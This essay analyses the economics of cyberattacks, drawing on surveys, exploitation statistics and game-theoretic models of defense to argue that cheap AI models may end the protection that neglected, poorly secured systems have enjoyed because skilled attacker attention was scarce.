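# How attackers allocate their attention, and how AI changes the cyber offense-defense balance

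## Why most insecure systems are left alone

Most people and organizations that use the internet protect their computers poorly, yet only a small fraction of them come to serious harm in any one year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, noted that close to two billion people were online, many neglected even basic precautions, and few seemed to become victims. He later asked, in *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" His explanation was economic rather than technical. Attacks take money and skilled time, and attackers spend both where they expect a return. Artificial intelligence (AI) now lets attackers do part of that work with much less of both, so systems that nobody has bothered to attack may become worth attacking.

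Many British businesses lack basic security measures, but few report serious harm. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a yearly study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), draws on Ipsos interviews with 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Only 34% of the firms had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, 47% used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and 24% had controls in all five areas that the government's Cyber Essentials scheme covers. Some 43% reported an attack of some kind, mostly phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). But only 3% suffered a cyber crime other than phishing, and 1% suffered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The median cost that firms put on their most disruptive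 incident was £0, and even at the 95th percentile it was £4,000. DSIT warns that firms can report only what they notice, and that a survey of this size captures rare, very expensive incidents badly, so the true harm is larger than these numbers suggest.

In the same survey, better protection does not go with fewer crimes. Two-factor authentication is in place at 90% of large businesses and 43% of micro businesses, the smallest class, yet 48% of large businesses suffered a cyber crime, compared with 17% of micro businesses. This doesn't mean that precautions are useless, because large firms also have more staff to receive phishing messages, more people watching for trouble and more to steal. But it does suggest that the attacker's potential gain matters at least as much as the victim's defenses.

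The pattern is similar for individuals. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 48% of people in England and Wales used two-factor authentication to guard their bank and card details in the year to March 2025. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) estimated 817,000 incidents of computer misuse (hacking and viruses) in the year to June 2026, fewer than two for every hundred people aged 16 and over. The number rose 23% in a year but remains 54% below its 2017 level. ONS separately estimated 4.5 million incidents of fraud, so an ordinary person is much more likely to lose money to deception than to hacking.

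Security teaching long started from one defender facing one determined attacker, which is the only reason it seems puzzling that most insecure systems are left alone. In this model the attacker tries everything, so a defense that doesn't block everything is worthless. Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) that the model cannot hold for everyone. If there were two million attackers, about a third of the number of people who write software for a living, each would still have a thousand internet users to deal with. Most users therefore never face such an attacker. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes the missing attacks to attackers' need to make a profit on average.

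### Flaws, exploits and skilled hours

A flaw is a mistake in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Once somebody publishes the flaw, usually along with a fix called a patch, it becomes a known flaw. It remains dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

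Attackers use very few of the flaws available to them. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, counted more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, of which attackers had used 422, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws of any age that attackers began to use with the number newly published. This ratio was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The number of published flaws rose 45% in six months, while exploitation grew 10%. Garrity cautions that the ratio may still rise, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published.

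Most insecure systems go unharmed even though attackers can see them. Anyone can run mass scanning, the automated probing of large parts of the internet for systems that look vulnerable. *Differentiating Between a Targeted Intrusion and an Automated Opportunistic Scanning* (Gruen, 2026) describes bots that continuously probe every publicly reachable address simply because it exists. But scanners can look only for weaknesses that somebody has already worked out, so they miss even severe flaws in products nobody has studied.

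Studying a product takes hours of skilled work. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) describes how the research organization RAND examined more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, many of them still secret. Once someone had found a flaw, developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days. At that pace, a developer who never had to search for flaws would finish about sixteen exploits a year. Undetected flaws in the same data survived for 6.9 years on average, which suggests that the people searching for them were spread thinly.

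Attackers use zero-days against a short list of products. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), counted 90 vulnerabilities that attackers used in 2025 before a patch was public. Of these, 39 were in operating systems and 21 in security and networking products. Attackers targeted the big technology companies' products most often, followed by those of security vendors. Google thinks groups seeking money used only nine of the 90, while spies and the companies that sell spyware to governments used more. The count leans somewhat toward famous products because investigators also look hardest there, and Google acknowledges that it can count only the zero-days somebody detects. Even so, 90 is a tiny number compared with the amount of software in use.

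The long tail consists of the many products and systems that each have few users or little value to an attacker. Attackers do exploit some of them. A third of the flaws that Garrity saw attackers start exploiting in early 2026 were in systems for managing websites, many of them in small WordPress add-ons. Still, most of the long tail goes unexamined. One explanation is an attention constraint, meaning that scarce skilled human time limits how many systems attackers can study and break into.

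If that explanation is right, much of the world's software is safe because skilled attention is expensive. Its safety depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with how much defenders must spend to stop them. In the long tail of neglected systems, defenders spend almost nothing. The thesis at issue is that AI will make skilled attention cheap and so tip the balance against these systems first, because they have no other defense.

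### Security by apathy

David Manheim, a policy researcher, made an early version of this argument in 2025. His *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* starts with an unpatched email server, an internet-connected clock radio, a toy drone, and the social media login of someone who is not famous. All are insecure, but this mostly does not matter because nobody is trying to break into them. Manheim calls such things "secure by apathy". He says this holds only if hacking is fairly expensive and there are richer or easier targets elsewhere.

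Cheap language models undermine the cost condition. Manheim expects criminals to run hundreds or thousands of copies of a model in parallel, each working on its own break-in and reacting faster than human defenders can. A success rate of a couple of percent would then be enough to overwhelm incident responders. He grants that AI will help defenders too, and takes no firm view on who gains in the long run, but he believes, citing the security writer Bruce Schneier, that attackers will benefit sooner. He also notes that a device can be worth attacking for what it connects to. A hacked refrigerator is a nuisance at worst, unless it gives an intruder a way to other machines on its home network.

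His evidence is weaker than his explanation. He cites FBI figures that show reported losses from internet crime growing about 40% a year toward $20 billion, but adds that hacking accounts for only a small part and the rest comes from scams and cryptocurrency losses. He also cites the first AI-powered ransomware and the first attacks by AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own), both from the third quarter of 2025. Yet he thinks that Anthropic, the AI company, exaggerated when it described one such campaign as autonomous, and he concedes that the models of the time might not have been good enough. None of this evidence measures attackers' apathy. It shows that criminals are adopting a new tool, but gives little indication of whether they have used it against clock radios and small firms' mail servers.

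### The price of elite attention

Thomas Ptacek, who was paid to find software flaws for fifteen years, came to a similar conclusion. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (30 March 2026), he writes that "a scarcity of elite attention" has protected everyone, alongside good engineering. For example, top exploit developers became experts in how computers draw fonts, a subject that didn't otherwise interest them, because that knowledge helped them break into web browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets. Nobody made a comparable effort for dull products. He writes that many important parts of those products "have never even seen a fuzzer", a standard tool that feeds a program malformed input until something breaks.

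Ptacek describes how IT departments across North America came to count on the best attackers working elsewhere. Regional banks and hospital chains run old routers, printers and databases, and repairing some of them means sending a person to the site. A criminal who breaks into one of these systems can collect a ransom, but a reliable way into Google's Chrome browser is worth far more, so the best attackers work on Chrome. Ptacek forecasts that the price of elite attention will fall almost to zero, and that attackers will then target everything. He worries more about organizations with old software, few security staff and slow patching than about browsers and phones, whose makers have money and expert staff and whose updates install automatically.

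He gives several reasons why the work suits AI models. They have been trained on large amounts of source code and on the published catalogue of known types of flaw. An exploit either works or fails, so success is easy to check. An agent will also keep searching for as long as someone pays to run it. In his view, keeping source code secret gives little protection, because agents can work from the compiled program.

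Most of Ptacek's evidence comes from a conversation with Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, whose team used the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity flaws. Ptacek reports that Carlini's success rate was almost 100%, and the flaws found included a serious one in a popular system for publishing websites. Ptacek also talked with other veterans over the course of a week. Some were seeing a sharp rise in valid flaw reports, and others had run agents over software they had once examined themselves and found severe flaws they had missed.

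This is testimony, part of it from an employee of the company that sells the model, and Ptacek gives no costs. The examples are also mostly well-known software, although a model that finds flaws in code experts have already searched should do at least as well on code no expert has read. But nobody in the essay has shown attackers using a model this way, and they would still have to turn the flaws into successful attacks.

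The colleagues Ptacek consulted all agreed with the direction of his forecast but doubted how far it would go. One, who works at a large vendor, expects layered defenses (several separate safeguards that an attacker must all get past) to keep exploitation difficult even after flaws become easy to find. This person also thinks agents will depend heavily on specialist analysis tools, which would leave an advantage with people who know how to use them. Another, whom Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, agrees that agents will produce working zero-days in almost everything, but only as variations on well-documented techniques. Many techniques have never been published, and it is unclear whether models can rediscover them.

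That last doubt should reassure the makers of Chrome more than a hospital with an old printer, because breaking into neglected software rarely requires secret techniques. In Ptacek's own experience, the boring findings tended to have the most impact. The doubt about layered defenses is more serious for the thesis, but it applies only to organizations that have such defenses. Other practitioners agreed with the essay. A week later, Jericho (2026) replied in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition* that Ptacek was right but had left out another major change that AI was bringing to security research.

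### Which cost has to fall

Manheim and Ptacek both expect cheap AI to end the protection of neglect, but they have different costs in mind. Ptacek writes mainly about fixed cost, what an attacker spends once per software product, whatever the number of victims: finding the flaw and building the exploit. Much of what Manheim describes is per-target cost, which an attacker pays again for each victim in adapting the attack, working inside the network and getting paid. Herley's condition for a profit-seeking attacker covers both. The average gain, counted over failed attempts as well as successful ones, must exceed the whole cost:

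E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the expected gain and C is the cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". He observes that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is.

The effect of a fall in C depends on which part of it falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an obscure product has 200 users and an attacker can expect $500 from each after allowing for failures, or $100,000 in all. If the exploit costs $150,000 to develop, no profit-seeking attacker will target the product. If it costs $1,000, the attack is profitable as long as the work on each victim costs less than $495. If that work costs $600, the attack loses money even when the exploit is free.

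If the fixed cost of developing exploits held attackers back, cheap exploits should soon lead to attacks on products with few users. If the cost per target was the obstacle, the number of published flaws should rise sharply, but the number of victims should barely change until AI also takes over the work that follows a break-in. For any given kind of system, which of these costs must fall, and how far, before attackers stop ignoring it?

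## How defenses combine: weakest link, total effort and weakest target

Whether a cheaper attack reaches a careless person depends partly on how careful everyone else is. Most poorly protected people and firms are not in constant trouble, though they would be if everyone's protection failed at its weakest link, as security writers often suggest. Economists have worked out other ways in which people's precautions combine, and one of them explains much better why so many poorly protected people avoid harm.

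### Several people, one system

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian used city walls to illustrate three ways that individual efforts combine into a defense. In the total effort case, all the builders work on one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their efforts. In the weakest link case, the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest stretch, so the smallest effort decides the outcome. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so the largest effort decides the outcome. Varian had in mind programmers and system administrators whose joint work keeps a computer system running.

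In his model each person i receives

P(F(x₁, x₂))·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the person's effort, cᵢ is what a unit of effort costs them, and vᵢ is what a working system is worth to them. F is the sum, minimum or maximum of the two efforts. P is the probability that the system works, which rises with F at a decreasing rate. Varian then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

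Some invented numbers show how the cases differ. Suppose a system works with probability P = 1 − e^(−F), and effort costs its two administrators, Anna and Ben, $10 a unit. A working system is worth $100 to Anna and $40 to Ben. Working alone, Anna would stop once the system had a 90% chance of working, and Ben would stop at 75%, because past those points more effort would cost them more than it adds in expected value.

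Under total effort, Anna does all the work and Ben free-rides, because she raises the probability to 90%, which is higher than he would pay for himself. If he did contribute, she would cut back by the same amount. Varian proved that this is the only equilibrium unless the two have exactly the same ratio of benefit to cost. He also proved that the group always ends up with too little effort. Anna and Ben together value the system at $140, so the best probability for them jointly is about 93%, but Anna ignores Ben's share of the benefit when she decides how much to do.

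With a weakest link, nobody can free-ride, because effort above the other person's is wasted. The person who cares least sets the limit for everybody, so Anna matches Ben and the system reaches 75% at most. It may do worse, because neither has a reason to start if each expects the other to do nothing. Varian treated the highest equilibrium as the likely one because both people prefer it.

In the best-shot case, one person again does all the work while the other free-rides. Varian concluded that the person with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does it, as under total effort. With the numbers above, it could also be Ben, because Anna would rather have 75% without any effort than do the work to get 90%.

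Varian found that if effort is harder for some people than for others, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A large group is likely to contain both somebody very diligent and somebody very careless.

Varian then adds an attacker to the model. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of effort to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep the attacker out. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to make the greatest effort possible. So the cost of attacking can fall a long way without any visible effect, until the attacker's ratio drops below the defender's and the defender has to switch to maximum effort.

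### Separate targets and a choosy attacker

Anna and Ben stand or fall together. Most households and firms run separate systems, and an attacker can break into one and leave the next alone. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?* (2008), modeled this as the weakest-target game, in which the attacker always hits whoever has the least protection. Each player ends up with

U = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

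M is the wealth the player starts with, p is the chance of an attack, and L is the loss it causes. The player can buy protection e at price b, or "self-insurance" s at price c, such as backups, which reduce the loss. H is 0 for the least protected player, on whom the attack succeeds, and 1 for everyone else.

This game has no equilibrium in which players make fixed choices. Each player wants to spend only slightly more than the least protected player, since that is enough to avoid being the target. But the least protected player can then spend slightly more than the others, which makes someone else the target. In the only equilibrium, players choose their protection at random within a range. For almost all prices and losses, they spend more in total than is best for the group, because much of the money goes into outspending one another. A planner in charge of all the machines would leave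 one unprotected, perhaps a honeypot (a decoy computer meant to attract intruders), and spend almost nothing on the rest.

In larger groups, people are also less likely to rely on backups alone, because they gamble that somebody else will be the easiest victim. The formula in *Secure or Insure?* implies that if full self-insurance, such as backups, costs half the expected loss, each of two players relies on it alone half the time. With 101 players, each does so less than 1% of the time.

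Grossklags and colleagues also found that a weakest-link system becomes fragile as it grows, because a rumor that one member may neglect their part is enough to make the others give up on protection and rely on insurance. A larger system is more likely to include a careless member. If each of 500 employees has a 1% chance of being careless, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them is.

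The weakest-target game suits an attacker who will take any machines, for example to send spam. But its attackers pay nothing to attack, and p is fixed in advance, so they never decide that attacking isn't worthwhile, and somebody always gets hit. The game can explain why attackers prefer one careless user to another, but not why they leave nearly all careless users alone.

Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore found a different reason for doing little. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, a single defender protects something of value against several possible threats, each with its own countermeasure, without knowing which threat is cheapest for the attacker to carry out. The attacker finds the cheapest one and uses it, the defender closes that gap, and the attacker moves on to the next. It can be rational for the defender to underinvest, let some attacks succeed, and spend only where they reveal a weakness.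 This works only if the early losses are bearable and the attacks come more or less one at a time, because an attacker who could try every threat at once would leave the defender little time to learn.

### Why a crowd is hard to rob

The missing piece is an attacker with a budget. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in the book version of *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, set a crowd of attackers against a much larger crowd of internet users. The attackers want only money and know none of the users personally. Each picks a kind of attack and tries it on as many people as possible, without knowing beforehand who is careless or who has anything worth taking. For one attacker and one kind of attack, the expected profit is

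U = (1 − Pr{SP}) · Σᵢ Pr{eᵢ}Gᵢ − C(N)

Pr{eᵢ} is the probability that the attack works on user i, which falls as that user's effort eᵢ rises. Gᵢ is the attacker's gain from user i if the attack works. Pr{SP} is the probability that a service provider such as a bank stops the fraud after the attack has worked. C(N) is the cost of trying the attack on all N users. The attack makes sense only if U is positive.

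The sum over all users makes this a total-effort defense. Every user who takes a precaution lowers the attacker's return a little, and if enough of them do, the attack loses money. The attacker then drops it, which also protects the users who took no precautions. Florêncio and Herley point out that the sum is not exact, because extra effort by people the attack could never have harmed changes nothing.

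Free-riding means something different here than in Varian's paper. Varian's users share one system, so each person's effort raises the probability that it works for everyone. Florêncio and Herley's users share no system, and one person's strong password helps a stranger only by making the whole campaign less profitable. The free ride is therefore all or nothing, because attackers either launch the campaign or don't. Varian's free-riders also depend on the single most motivated person, whereas a careless internet user depends on the average behavior of millions of strangers who don't know they are protecting anyone.

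An attacker who wants one particular person's money is in another situation:

(1 − Pr{SP}) · Pr{e}G − C(1)

An attacker targeting one person looks for the attack with the best chance of success for its cost, which is by definition that person's weakest link, so the person can't safely neglect any defense. Mass attackers don't treat each user this way because C(1), the cost of going after one person individually, is far higher than C(N)/N, the average cost per person in bulk. Attacking fewer people also saves them little. Florêncio and Herley suggest that someone might reach 350 million people with spam for $100 but could not reach 3.5 million for $1.

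Their best-known example is the user whose bank password is her dog's name. She has $100 in the account and looks like an easy target. Suppose that 1% of users choose such a password, that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of users, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. Then an attacker gets into one account for every million tried. Since the trick is simple, others will use it too. If 100 attackers get into the same account, they share the $100, and the average return per account tried is one ten-thousandth of a cent. An attacker who already knew that she used her dog's name could profit from her account, but finding her costs more than the attacker would earn.

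Florêncio and Herley conclude that the diversity of users' defenses can matter more than how strong those defenses are. Users can all be careless and still avoid harm if they are careless in different ways, because no single attack then works on enough of them to be worthwhile. Florêncio and Herley's account differs from the weakest-target game in that even the least protected user escapes if too few others share the same weakness.

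They built the model to explain facts that were already known, such as why criminals hijack the accounts of an estimated fewer than 5% of users a year when nearly everyone reuses passwords. The model explains these facts well, but nobody has tested it very hard, and they offer little direct evidence of what attackers spend. It also leaves out attackers with a particular victim in mind, such as spies and personal enemies, and covers consumers, not companies. The security firm Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes a similar claim about organizations, describing many of their security programs as "implicitly calibrated to attacker scarcity".

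### From total effort back to the weakest link

Another invented example shows how the protection ends. An attack on 1,000,000 accounts succeeds on 1 in 1,000 and yields $100 each time, so it brings in $100,000, or $0.10 per account tried. If each attempt costs $1, the campaign would lose $900,000, so nobody launches it. The 1,000 vulnerable users are safe, even though an attacker who could identify them would collect $100 for each $1 attempt. If each attempt costs $0.05, the campaign makes a profit of $50,000, so attackers try all million accounts and 1,000 people lose their money. Those people are no more careless than before, but the caution of the other 999,000 protected them only while an attempt cost more than $0.10.

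The same arithmetic gives the number of vulnerable accounts that an attacker needs in order to break even:

| Cost per account tried | Cost of trying 1,000,000 accounts | Vulnerable accounts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| $0.10 | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| $0.05 | $50,000 | 500 |
| $0.001 | $1,000 | 10 |
| $0.0001 | $100 | 1 |

In the last row, an attack covers its cost if one person in a million is careless. At that price, being rare no longer protects careless people, and diversity doesn't help much either, because attackers can afford to try hundreds of tricks that each work on only a handful of people.

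From the user's side, what changes is the number of attacks that actually arrive. If a user would fall for attack k with probability pₖ, the chance of falling for at least one of Q attacks is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_Q)

A user's risk depends only on the attacks that somebody launches. Suppose there are 20 kinds of attack and a user has a 5% chance of falling for each. The user's risk is about 10% if only two of them are profitable enough to launch, and 64% if all 20 are. If the user is certain to fall for one of those 20, the risk is 100%, however good the other defenses are. So as the cost per attempt approaches zero, attackers try every attack on everyone, and each user's security is only as good as its weakest link, as it is for someone with a determined personal enemy.

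Attackers could start looking for each user's weakest link if attempts at scale are cheap, or if C(1), the cost of studying a single victim, falls. The dog's-name attack fails partly because a simple program can rarely find the dog's name, and paying a person to look would cost too much. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that large language models can now run targeted attacks widely without human experts. If so, the gap between C(1) and C(N)/N that has discouraged such searches is starting to close.

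In 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought their own attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but noted that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 in three years. In the example above, a ninefold fall would bring a $1 attempt down to about 11 cents, which is still just too expensive. A 900-fold fall would bring it down to about a tenth of a cent, and the attack would be profitable with a dozen vulnerable accounts in a million. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and treats attacks with low success rates as already worthwhile at a massive scale, though it does so while describing the threat and doesn't work out a budget.

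A simulation in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows a similar switch for a single defender, who chooses how much to spend before the attacker responds. When the attacker's cost is 4 or more, in the model's units, basic security is enough to deter attack and the defender buys nothing extra. When the cost is 0.125, the best plan puts all the additional money into responding faster. This cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, compared with a defender who could only spend more on discovery. These figures depend on the parameters chosen, but they suggest that defenders who can no longer count on deterrence should care more about how quickly they can remove an intruder.

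Those who relied most on the free ride have the most to lose. They include the understaffed, slow-to-patch organizations that Ptacek worries about, which Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025).

### Where the result could fail

The argument holds only if attacks are cheap at every stage. Even when each attempt costs almost nothing, a campaign can lose money because of the fixed cost of developing the attack or the work on each victim after a break-in.

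The gains must not fall either, and it matters why they fall. Florêncio and Herley stress that attackers collide. If m of them break into the same account, each gets about 1/m of the money, so the easiest victims are worth the least to any one attacker. In the example, a single attacker who pays $0.05 per account makes a profit of $50,000, two who share the gains break even, and a third would make all of them lose money. Collisions limit the number of attackers but don't protect the victims, who lose their money to the first one anyway.

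If what attackers steal lost value, people would be better protected, because even a lone attacker would earn less. When Florêncio and Herley wrote, stolen bank and card details already sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar, which they took as a sign that turning access into cash is hard. If many cheap break-ins cut the gain from $100 to $10, the attack would be profitable only at a cost below one cent per account.

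The last condition is that nobody can block the attempts in bulk. A bank sees all its customers' logins and transfers, so its fraud checks protect careful and careless customers alike. Florêncio and Herley call these checks a best-shot defense because the attacker fails if any one of them catches the fraud. They think improving them may be a bank's best investment. In the example, stopping 99% of the thefts lowers the break-even price from ten cents per account to a tenth of a cent.

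How good the blocking must be depends on the price of an attempt. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack costs cₐ, brings bₐ if it succeeds, and meets a defense that stops it with probability p_d. It pays only while bₐ(1 − p_d) is greater than cₐ, which means that defenders must keep p_d at or above

1 − cₐ/bₐ

to make attackers give up. Put the average gain of $0.10 per account in place of bₐ. At $0.05 an attempt, the bank has to stop half of the thefts. At a tenth of a cent it has to stop 99%, and at a hundredth of a cent 99.9%. A large bank may manage that. A small firm that runs its own mail server has no such provider watching over it, and has to rely on whatever layers of defense it has set up itself.

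## What makes a software product worth attacking

Whether anyone tries to break into a small firm's mail server depends on the fixed cost of the exploit and the cost of using it on each target. Herley explained in 2010 how the per-target cost limits which victims an attacker chooses, and Carlini and colleagues explained in 2025 how the fixed cost limits which software.

### Attacking everyone or choosing a few

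In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley writes C(N) for the cost of attacking N users. The reward is

R(N) = N · Y · V̄

where Y, the yield, is the share of attacked users who become victims, and V̄ is the average amount the attacker gets from each victim. The profit is P(N) = R(N) − C(N).

Doubling the number of users attacked doubles the reward, but it may not double C(N), the cost of attacking N users. In a scalable attack, such as spam or a self-spreading virus, C(2N) is less than 2C(N), so the profit more than doubles. In a targeted attack, which Herley calls non-scalable, the attacker puts effort into each user, so C(2N) equals 2C(N) and the profit only doubles. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) reported that Herley, presenting the paper at a workshop, said that with a scalable attack "you attack everyone as often as possible".

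He compared the two using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, and assumed that the spammer just broke even. A targeted attacker who spends an hour at the minimum wage on each person reaches only 386 people for the same $2,800. To earn as much as the spammer, she needs a higher yield, more valuable victims, or both. With t for the targeted attacker and s for the scalable one, the condition is

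(Yₜ/Yₛ) × (V̄ₜ/V̄ₛ) ≥ Nₛ/Nₜ

Here the right-hand side is about 900,000.

Herley thought that competing on yield alone was a poor plan for a targeted attacker, even though spam yields are tiny. Pharmaceutical spam found 28 buyers in 350 million emails, and the targeted attacker could match that by persuading 28 of her 386 people. But greeting-card spam infected 3.8 computers per million emails. At that rate, 350 million emails would infect 1,330 computers, more than the targeted attacker would infect even if she succeeded with all 386 people.

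Mass attackers also drive down the price of whatever they steal, while the targeted attacker's cost per person stays the same. In his 2014 article, Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in developed countries. That is 10 to 18 cents each, enough for 50 to 90 seconds of minimum-wage work, which is too little to pay anyone to study a computer's owner.

### Value has to be visible and concentrated

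The targeted attacker therefore has to look for victims worth far more than average. According to Herley, this works only if value is concentrated, so that a few people have most of it, and visible, so that the attacker can tell who they are. Otherwise she can do no better than attack at random, which the mass attacker does with far less effort per victim.

Many kinds of value are very concentrated. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull the average up. This concentration helps an attacker who picks her targets, but she loses by spending time on almost anyone who isn't a valuable target. Herley concluded that an ordinary user escapes targeted attacks because of "the worthlessness of the average facebook page" rather than because of any precautions. Attackers also have to guess who is worth the effort, and mistakes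 can use up all their profit.

Herley also worked out how cheap personal attention would have to be for mass attackers to add it, since the extra cost must be smaller than the extra reward. In an experiment he cited, 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for tailored ones, 4.5 times as many. The spam campaign earned only $0.000008 per email, so he calculated that even with 4.5 times the yield, tailoring would be profitable only if it added no more than $0.00002 to the cost of each message. He concluded that scalable attacks have to be entirely automated.

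*Attack Once, Compromise All* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) suggests that AI may have overturned this result. The measured prices support this only in part. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put the cost of generating an email tailored with a person's social media data at $0.002 to $0.004, using GPT-4-generation models. This is at least 100 times too expensive for Herley's spam campaign. But if tailoring multiplies the yield by 4.5, it would be profitable in any campaign that earns a little over a tenth of a cent per generic email. Newer, cheaper models would lower that threshold. The attack is still not scalable in Herley's sense, because twice as many tailored emails cost twice as much, but AI has cut the cost per person from an hour's wage to a fraction of a cent.

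### Why an exploit needs an audience

Carlini and colleagues applied similar arithmetic to software in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

An attack becomes more profitable if each victim brings in more money, if there are more victims, or if the exploit costs less. The model covers attackers who want money and leaves out spies and saboteurs, who may accept a loss.

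The cost being subtracted is the fixed cost of developing an exploit. Before attackers can find a flaw they have to understand the program, often by working backwards from the compiled version, and this takes as long for a program with a thousand users as for one with a million. Building the exploit doesn't get easier with fewer users either. Popular programs do cost more to attack, because testers have already removed the easy flaws. A product with 10,000 users has a thousandth as many potential victims as one with 10 million. An exploit for the smaller product is probably much cheaper, but Carlini and colleagues point out that it is not a thousand times cheaper.

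*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes each exploit as a "bespoke artifact" made for one flaw in one program, and treats market share as a multiplier of the exploit's reach. One working exploit for software with half the market exposes half of all reachable machines, while a flaw in software with 0.1% of the market exposes very few, even if the flaw is of the most common type.

Suppose a hypothetical product has 10,000 users. An attacker can reach 1% of them and get $50 from each, so the product is worth $5,000 to the attacker. If finding a flaw and building an exploit costs $50,000, the attack loses $45,000 and attackers ignore the product. If the cost falls to $500, the attack earns $4,500, even though the product and its users haven't changed.

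Each user is worth 50 cents to the attacker on average, so the number of users needed to break even is the fixed cost divided by $0.50. A fixed cost of $50,000 requires 100,000 users, and a fixed cost of $500 requires 1,000. A product with 10 million users would be worth $5 million, so an attacker could spend $1 million on the exploit and still make $4 million. An attack on a product with 1,000 users would lose money even if the exploit cost only $50,000. Carlini and colleagues assume somewhat less profit per user, since they estimate that an attacker with a fixed cost of about $1,000 needs several thousand users to expect a profit.

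Honest researchers also have little financial reason to examine small products. Carlini and colleagues note that large projects may pay tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a report of a serious flaw, while small ones rarely have anyone to report it to. Researchers also see less reason to look where they expect no attackers. As a result, most of the easy flaws in small products remain. If some products are unprofitable for a human to attack but profitable to attack with a language model, they probably contain many flaws that no person ever had a reason to look for.

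A model that finds flaws cheaply removes only part of the fixed cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) treats bugs, exploitable vulnerabilities and complete exploit chains as separate products, and warns against assuming that the price of a production-quality chain will fall to the cost of running a model. In the example, if finding the flaw made up $40,000 of the $50,000 fixed cost and became free, the remaining $10,000 would still be twice what the product is worth.

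### Profitable, but less profitable than something else

Under Carlini's formula, any product with a positive value is worth attacking. But a skilled person can work on only one exploit at a time and will choose the most profitable one. Someone who could earn $100,000 from an exploit for a popular product would not spend that time on a small product worth $4,500 to them. Carlini and colleagues set this constraint aside by assuming that attackers can exchange time and money freely, which they say is a simplification.

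Adam O'Donnell, a security researcher, calculated a relative threshold of this kind for Macs in 2008. According to TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011), he found that attacking Macs would pay better than attacking Windows PCs once Macs made up 16% of all computers. He assumed that Mac owners had no antivirus software and that PC owners had software that stopped 80% of attacks. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same number. If Macs have a share m, an attack on Macs reaches m of all computers, while an attack on PCs succeeds on 20% of the remaining 1 − m. The two are equal when m is one sixth.

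Better PC defenses lower the market share at which Macs become worth attacking. If antivirus software stopped 90% of attacks on PCs, the same arithmetic would make Macs the better target at a share of about 9%. A small platform can therefore become a target without any change in its own security or popularity, because the large one has become harder to attack.

In February 2011, Macs accounted for between 11.7% and 17.6% of visits to popular websites in the US, Canada and several European countries. That spring, a fake antivirus program that stole Mac users' card details appeared, along with a toolkit that let people without technical skills build password-stealing pages for Mac browsers. O'Donnell said in Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* that criminals were "testing the waters". The timing fits his model but is weak evidence for it. TUAW pointed out that analysts had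 been predicting a wave of Mac malware since 2004, and that many of those warning about it worked for companies that sold security products.

The need to build new tools also kept attackers away from Macs. A security expert interviewed for Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* thought that Macs and recent versions of Windows were about equally hard to break into. But criminals could buy ready-made malware for Windows, and there was no real market for Mac malware.

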